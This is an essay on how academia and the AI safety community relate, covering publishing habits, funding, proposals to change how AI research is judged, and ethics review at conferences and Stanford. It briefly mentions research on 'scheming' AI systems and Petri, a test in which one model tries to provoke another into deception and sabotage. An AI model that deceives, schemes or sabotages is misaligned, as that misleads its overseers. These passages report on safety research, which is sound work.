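Non-profits free researchers from both company publication review and the academic need to publish. A commenter on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that progress in a field without settled methods usually comes from one person or a small group in constant contact, not from many people working through a list of simplified problems. The post's author replied that breakthroughs need well-defined problems and that publishing papers forces researchers to define them. Another reader suggested that the safety community create a clear shared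 test, the ImageNet of alignment, and leave academics to produce the winning systems.

The historical evidence for that proposal is mixed. A commenter objected that Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had done a disproportionate share of the work on reverse-engineering neural networks, even though the problem was well defined and open to academics. The author replied that academics had created SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both examples are accurate, but they come from different branches of interpretability.

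### Krueger's complaint and the replies

In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger thought they should publish anyway. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) adds another reason for not publishing, which he described as cynical. Researchers who don't publish formally are protected from competition, because anyone interested in their work has to come to them and no stronger rival arrives to show that they were wrong.

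Several readers rejected the idea of a moat because forum posts are free for anyone to read, whereas many journals charge for access. A researcher who posts only on a forum also risks losing credit if an academic later publishes the same idea. Krueger replied that he was pointing out what people's habits allowed them to avoid, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

The argument about time was more serious. One full-time alignment researcher estimated that for some people and projects, writing for conferences would halve their actual research, or worse if it changed what they chose to study. This researcher wrote in detail for forums, talked to neuroscientists directly, and believed more of them knew the work this way than would have read it in a journal. Another reader, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, found public comments arrived faster than journal reviews and contained more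 discussion.

A reader who had written for both forums and journals argued that researchers will write too few clear papers if they consider only their own effort, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The reader also thought it was easy to mistake a forum post for progress when a peer reviewer would quickly have shown that someone had already done the work. That seems right for the average researcher, though the person with two years of successful outreach may be an exception. As the reader suggested, a carefully written preprint would provide much of the benefit with less work.

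Many of these researchers do now publish. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its participants and 7,800 citations to those papers, or about 52 per paper. A reader of Transformer wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, which is hard to reconcile with 150 papers from more than 450 participants unless several of them usually share a paper. Most alumni who answered a MATS survey had published something since the programme, but according to the survey's own analysis, successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to reply. Respondents credited MATS with professional connections and a stronger CV more often than with new skills, so in that respect the fellowship works much like a prestigious university.

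### Insularity, review and money

Critics of the outside system say its researchers talk mostly to each other. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and they share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Hiring this way saves time, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will question the group's beliefs.

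Safety researchers who work across disciplines can repeat existing work and interpret their results wishfully. Academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, ignore the published literature and rediscover known methods. Some researchers have compared studies of "scheming" AI systems to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group who already believed that very powerful AI was near. The researchers who made the comparison take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

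The same few funders also support much of the field. The evaluation non-profit METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. Several of METR's staff came from leading AI companies or from organisations with ties to its community's main donors. The publication Transformer found no sign of bad faith, but because METR evaluates those companies' models, outsiders may question its independence.

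A small group of funders can also steer the field towards one subject. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. But interpretability is also the largest safety subject at the main conferences, where many authors probably find it interesting for its own sake.

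People replying to these criticisms point out that academic review has problems too. ICML has had to condemn reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviewing. A reader of Transformer thought the charge of insularity was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another said that the criticism hardly applied to research on AI governance. But someone who runs a safety training programme agreed with the critics that the field behaves like a start-up and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

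A lawyer who commented on the same article feared that technical researchers spend years on a project and then hope somebody else will deal with the law and policy, without knowing who. Researchers who leave the university no longer have to satisfy a tenure committee, but they still have to find collaborators in fields such as psychology and law.

### Whether universities pushed safety researchers out

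Academics distrusted the safety community, many safety researchers chose not to write academic papers, and each made the other worse. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old distrust to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. This distrust would have made it harder to find a supervisor or a sympathetic reviewer. But the researchers Krueger asked said they had no need or wish to write papers, and didn't complain that conferences had rejected them. Their answers are weak evidence that the conferences were open to them, since people who expect rejection may never submit.

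Some of the distance between academia and alignment research came from the field's founders. A reader of *Publish or perish* wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had a grudge against academia, that others had adopted his attitude, and that this held back alignment even in organisations he had nothing to do with. Claims circulating on LessWrong added to the distance. Krueger wrote there that some established academics saw the forum's members as very confident but poorly informed.

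People also disagree about mentoring. Defenders of universities say that universities have far more senior people who can train beginners. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* answered that those senior people often have little useful to say about safety, and that most students doing safety research had advisers without very good ideas about it. If so, even a student at a good university could have had a sensible reason to leave.

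The main conferences accept plenty of papers from people with links to safety organisations, so exclusion is now a poor explanation for why technical safety work goes unpublished. A reader of Transformer said that the MATS scholars who still don't publish are those whose results don't interest academics. This lack of interest may be a fair judgement of the results or a fault in academic taste, and it is difficult to tell which without looking at each project.

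### New posts and meeting places

Universities have begun to hire people who work across disciplines. Kasirzadeh holds a joint appointment in philosophy and in software and societal systems at Carnegie Mellon, and in late 2025 Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University. Academics seem to want more funding than is available. According to a reader of Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support from its 2025 alignment fund.

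Some new forums also bring safety and ethics together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI covers both, although Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models and safety that carried Columbia University's name, has 20 authors from 15 organisations. Only three of these are universities, and the others include Meta, Google DeepMind, Mozilla and several non-profits.

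Funding university posts may not change what people study. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that a university given a donation for a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to the press release. The commenter preferred to fund specific projects by specific professors.

Outside interest drew academics to mechanistic interpretability, though not always for the best reasons. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that natural language processing researchers had taken it up partly because students needed advisers and funders needed someone to give grants to.

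Much depends on who grants tenure in a joint post or a new centre. Zheng and colleagues found that departments, especially at top universities, tend to hire people whose research resembles that of existing staff. A lawyer hired by a safety centre still has to satisfy the law faculty if only that faculty can grant tenure. A university could avoid this by letting the centre grant tenure, or by agreeing in writing, before the lawyer starts, how much a paper co-written with a computer scientist will count towards tenure.

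## Proposals to redefine progress in AI research

Suppose a university group invents a training method that raises a language model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 70% to 74%. The method also lowers the share of requests for dangerous help that the model refuses, from 95% to 94%. The group might not measure refusals, but if it did, reviewers today would probably see a good result with a minor flaw. Researchers have made four proposals that would change how reviewers judge a paper like this, which would also affect grants and promotions.

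| Proposal | Review form | Grant call | Promotion file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use several standards at once | Separate scores that nobody averages | Fixed-term money for exploratory work | Credit for excellence by any accepted standard |
| Reward ideas over leaderboard gains | What does the idea predict, and did the experiment look for it? | Small experiments are enough | Ideas that other people have tested or used |
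| Drop general intelligence as the goal | Which specific goal does the work serve? | Money and computing power for many goals | Credit for progress towards different goals |
| Count only safety gains beyond what capability brings | Effects on safety and capability, side by side | A plan for measuring both | Safety claims that survive this comparison |

The proposals are mostly about reviewing, so several entries for grants and promotion apply their principles to cases the proposals barely cover.

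### Several standards at once

Reviewers already judge papers on novelty, correctness and benchmark performance, but conferences tend to combine these judgements into one ranking. Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping separate rankings and accepting the best papers from each. Suppose a conference has two places. Paper A gets 9 out of 10 for benchmark performance and 3 for novelty, and Paper B gets 3 and 9. Paper C gets 7 and 6, and Paper D gets 6 and 7. If the organisers average the scores, C and D get in with 6.5 each. If they accept the top paper in each ranking, A and B get in.

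Lotfi and colleagues would also use a lottery to choose between papers of nearly equal merit that have passed a basic quality check. If most reviewers share a bias towards benchmark scores, adding more reviewers won't remove it, but a lottery gives unfashionable papers the same chance as the others in the draw. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since a paper near the cut-off at NeurIPS already has about an even chance of acceptance.

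They also want exploratory work to have its own venues, funding and career credit, because an idea may turn out to be useful for something its inventors never considered. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait takes on a new function, as jaw bones did when they became part of the mammalian ear. In AI, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM, a network design, in 1997. It attracted little attention for about a decade, then became the basis of widely used voice assistants.

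Protection could also shelter bad research. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't tell which neglected ideas are good and which deserve neglect. They would therefore protect exploratory work for a limited time, require it to meet some standard of excellence, and check afterwards what it produced.

Benchmarks have worked very well, which is a stronger reason to be cautious about these proposals. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks help select among ideas that somebody first has to keep working on. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, used an architecture that grew out of machine translation research. Translation researchers had kept their own conferences and standards for decades. But they had benchmarks too, so the example supports having separate research communities more than it supports relying less on scores.

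Researchers also cannot observe the ideas that their field has lost. Lotfi and colleagues argue that acting on their view would waste some effort if they are wrong, while ignoring it could mean discarding what the field most needs if they are right. That is a fair argument for a modest experiment, though it applies to almost any neglected approach. A lottery would provide some evidence, because researchers could compare the later influence of papers that won and lost by chance. The comparison would be imperfect, since the losing papers could be published elsewhere.

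Under this proposal, the hypothetical mathematics paper could be accepted for its benchmark score alone. A paper has to excel in only one ranking, so its weaker safeguards wouldn't count against it even if another ranking measured safety. Using several standards would therefore help unusual safety papers get published without discouraging capability papers that make systems less safe.

### Ideas instead of scores

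In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Toronto asks authors to state an idea about how a system behaves, work out what pattern it predicts in real models, and then design an experiment to look for that pattern.

In an example invented by Diaz-Rodriguez, the hypothesis is that a language model sticks more closely to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. If so, the model's text should become closer in meaning to the prompt. A researcher could test this by giving several freely available models passages of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents, which the models can't have memorised. The researcher would also test an older type of network that lacks the mechanism thought to cause the effect, and so should show no trend.

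A reviewer might ask for experiments with much longer prompts and the newest commercial models. Diaz-Rodriguez would tell reviewers not to demand these unless the paper's claim depends on them. This would help a university group with four GPUs, whether it worked on capability or safety.

The mathematics paper would not meet this standard if it offered only a higher score, but it could if its authors explained the result. They might propose that the method makes the model follow all instructions more closely, which would predict both better mathematics and fewer refusals. The authors would then have a reason to report the weaker safeguards as evidence for their explanation, though the method itself would be no safer.

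Researchers who design their own tests can tune them, perhaps unconsciously, to confirm what they already believe. A public benchmark makes this harder because someone else chose the questions. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that clear predictions and control experiments can make a small test just as rigorous. That is plausible if reviewers can check that the researchers made their predictions before seeing the results.

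A more specific problem for safety is that Diaz-Rodriguez accepts patterns that hold on average, with some exceptions. This is reasonable for studying how models usually work, but a safety researcher may care most about the exceptions, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases can be dangerous.

In a related proposal, Qiu's *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) separates three kinds of progress: a better score on a benchmark, a better method, and a better understanding or solution of the real problem. For example, researchers who want to sharpen blurry photographs often shrink sharp ones digitally and train a network to restore them. The network may get excellent scores but still do badly on photographs from a real camera, because cameras lose detail in other ways.

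Qiu thinks it is rational for researchers to start with a fashionable model and a public dataset, because reviewers can easily compare the results. Qiu therefore wants the field to reward people for defining problems and diagnosing failures as well. This would help interdisciplinary safety researchers, because defining the problem is often a large part of their work.

### General intelligence as the goal

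*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) criticises the field's goal more than its tests. It argues that the term "AGI" makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't. For example, a company could meet either of two definitions linked to OpenAI without meeting the other. OpenAI's public definition concerns systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports cited in the paper, required systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits.

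They also think that aiming for generality lets developers put off difficult decisions, such as which tasks matter most. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but this is hard to do for a system expected to handle any task in any setting.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, that the field pursue many goals at once, and that people from other disciplines and affected communities help choose those goals. Funders could then spread computing power across several approaches instead of concentrating it on AGI.

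A reviewer who agreed would ask what the extra four points in the mathematics paper are for. If the researchers want to help schoolchildren with algebra, they could test the model with schoolchildren, and its weaker safeguards would matter a great deal. The reviewer wouldn't accept that mathematics is a step towards AGI as a sufficient answer.

Another option is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI, like the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions could solve some of the problems. But they think people find AGI attractive because it gives the whole field one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term is too hyped for careful definitions to fix.

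Nobody, including those who would choose AGI, has the authority to choose a goal for all AI research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would involve more people in setting goals, but funders with limited money would still have to reject some projects. If the field needs one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and many people who want to build AGI would say they share it.

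The proposal by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues need not threaten academic freedom. Reviewers can stop giving extra credit for pursuing general intelligence without restricting what professors study, as a university ban would. It is less clear whether funders can do the same, because a professor who can't get money for a subject may be unable to study it. The best protection is to have many funders with different goals, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues already favour that kind of variety.

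The proposal would have a limited effect on safety. Companies could keep trying to build AGI whatever universities decided. Researchers who worry about AGI would also still need the concept to prepare for it, even if they don't want it built.

### Safety gains beyond added capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika compare three models. Model B has a better safety score than Model A but is no more capable. Model C improves on A in both respects. B is clearly an advance in safety, but C might not be, because a more capable model can also do more damage.

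The ratio of safety to capability that they want researchers to improve is awkward here, because dividing by the capability gain is impossible when that gain is zero, as it is for Model B. It is easier to subtract the safety gain that capability alone would normally bring:

extra safety gain = S − b × C

The extra safety gain is S − bC, where S is the change in the safety score, C is the change in the capability score, and b is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. If refusals of dangerous requests usually rise by a quarter of a point for each point on the mathematics benchmark, a method that adds four points in mathematics should add one point in refusals. The invented paper's method adds four points in mathematics but loses one in refusals, so its extra safety gain is −1 − (0.25 × 4), or −2.

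The rule applies to claims about safety, so a conference could still accept the paper as capability research. The paper would have to report both numbers and couldn't present the method as an advance in safety.

A one-point fall in the refusal rate for dangerous requests matters more when the rate starts out higher. A fall from 95% to 94% raises the number of dangerous answers by a fifth, but a fall from 99.9% to 98.9% makes it 11 times as large. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend thinking in "nines" of reliability. If p is the chance of success, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine, 99.9% is three, and each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

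Authors could game this rule by choosing a capability test on which their method adds little. Reviewers could prevent this by requiring a standard set of tests, like the twelve benchmarks in the safetywashing study. The safety score is harder to protect, because subtracting capability won't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are more optimistic about safety benchmarks than Lotfi and colleagues are, because they think benchmarks make a problem concrete and attract people to it. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) offers some support for this view. It describes Petri, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and a third scores the conversation. Misalignment scores from Petri fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research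 at Anthropic, said his team finally had an imperfect but extremely useful score to improve.

This is good evidence that a score can speed up safety work, but weaker evidence that the models became safer in use, because Anthropic's researchers were trying to improve the same kind of score. Rinehart also warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

Capability research has its own benefits and can also help safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before learning a particular task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. They don't want to stop capability research, but they reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capability in order to study future dangers, because other people will advance it anyway. Events have largely supported them, since companies built ChatGPT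 and academics then studied it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule offers little to a lawyer who works out who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes, because that work produces no score to report. A promotion committee would have to read the work to judge it. Hendrycks and Mazeika do recognise this kind of contribution elsewhere. They argue that accidents in complicated systems rarely have a single cause, so researchers shouldn't have to show that their work fixes one particular failure. Regulations and an organisation's attitude to safety also matter.

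### Why critics target methods more than goals

Of the four proposals, only the one about AGI is mainly an attack on a goal, which seems to be typical. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result, and used an AI model to sort them by their main claim.

| Main claim | Papers | Share |
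|---|---|---|
| The field should improve an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
| The field should take up a new direction | 33 | 17.3% |
| This is the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| This is what will happen or become important | 4 | 2.1% |

A person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's answers gave the same label 81% of the time. The two largest groups only roughly match criticism of methods and criticism of goals. The sample's paper on AGI argues that researchers should both drop an old goal and adopt new ones.

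Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the imbalance. A reviewer can check whether a benchmark is faulty, but has to make a judgement about the future to decide whether the field should change direction. Junior researchers may fear that a hiring committee will dismiss a paper about the field's direction as speculation. The conferences also don't tell reviewers how to recognise a good proposal for a new direction. Finally, authors learn what to write from the papers they see.

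These explanations are reasonable, but the ratings don't show that reviewers penalise ambition. On a ten-point scale, papers that proposed new directions averaged 6.29 and papers that criticised existing practices averaged 6.24. Authors may avoid big claims because they expect a penalty that reviewers don't impose. The data could also miss a real penalty, because rejected papers that their authors withdrew aren't public. Or it may be easier to find a fault in a benchmark than to think of a good new direction.

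Yang and colleagues also looked at well-known papers that did change the field's direction, including the 2012 ImageNet result and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Each gave other people something to build on or test, and none mainly argues for a new direction by Yang and colleagues' definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, described five types of safety problem and proposed experiments on each. Yang and colleagues chose the examples by hand, but the examples at least show that researchers can change a field's goals without writing papers about those goals.

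Only one of the 191 papers stated what observation would undermine its position. Yang and colleagues propose requiring every author to include such a sentence. They also want reviewers to judge proposals for new directions by separate criteria, such as whether a proposal is specific enough to pursue.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible benefits and harms to society. NeurIPS said on one page that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but on another that they could reject papers on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) suggests that this left authors unsure how much the statement mattered.

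In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, often by stating that it did not apply to their work. A quarter of authors in machine-learning theory declined, compared with 1% of those working on the social aspects of machine learning. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times, although a word count is a crude measure of what people meant.

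Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. Efficiency was the most common type of impact, appearing in 30% of them, compared with 24% for bias, 19% for privacy and 6% for effects on jobs. Some authors wrote only about technical benefits, and others discussed harm in a single sentence at the end.

Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, and several of that paper's co-authors had worked mainly on analyzing the model's possible harms. In a survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statements, but 16% had asked for outside help. The requirement may therefore have started a few conversations between disciplines.

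NeurIPS replaced broader impact statements with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst and colleagues think one year was too short for a fair test, especially with so little guidance. They add that authors had little reason to write the required statements well. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) note in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders usually ask how a project will benefit society, which gives grant applicants little reason to mention risks.

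Conferences have since relied more on ethics flags, which reviewers raise when they have ethical concerns about a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026. About a quarter of these were neither rejected nor withdrawn, so a flag did not automatically block a paper. The researchers traced 446 of the other 1,857 to a later public version and compared it with the original submission.

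| What the authors changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes in the last row included removing people's identities from data and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version of the paper.

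The 17% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the flags were justified, and usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Nishi and colleagues also didn't measure how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, which might be just as rare. And they couldn't count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag.

Timing is probably part of the problem, since authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and would require authors to tell the next conference about any earlier flags.

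### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford tried reviewing research at a much earlier stage, as *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes. The Ethics and Society Review is a panel of professors from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology who consider risks to society. University ethics boards normally protect people who take part in experiments, and under American guidance they should not consider the long-term effects of applying the results.

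Applicants for a grant from Stanford HAI submit a short statement of their project's main risks and what they will do about them. For example, a system meant to help a college keep its students might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The applicants could plan to test the system separately on different groups and add an expert on disadvantaged students to the team.

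HAI first decides on merit which proposals it would like to fund. The panel then reviews the statements and can ask for changes. HAI releases the money only when this process is complete. The panel may advise against a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further discussion of all the large grants and 29% of the small ones. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The Stanford Daily reports 67% for one group of respondents.

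These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the projects became safer. The researchers were judging the effect on their own work, and they may have wanted to please a university that could fund them again. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects without a review. The 58% also can't be compared directly with the 17% for ethics flags, because the first is based on researchers' own reports and the second on changes to papers. Still, people would plausibly change a plan more readily than a finished experiment.

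The review interferes with academic freedom only a little, because applicants can look for money elsewhere and the panel tries to reduce a project's risks but doesn't require applicants to eliminate them. It would interfere more if every funder used the same panel. Copying the process at a conference would be difficult, because NeurIPS received about 750 times as many submissions in 2026 as the panel reviewed in its first year.

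Stanford has kept the review. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) contains advice from a group of scholars based on five years of running it. The panel has also received requests from researchers outside the grant programme. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still requires a risk statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects. Another criterion is how well a project integrates several disciplines, so an applicant who brings in a lawyer or a philosopher to deal with a risk may strengthen the proposal on both criteria.
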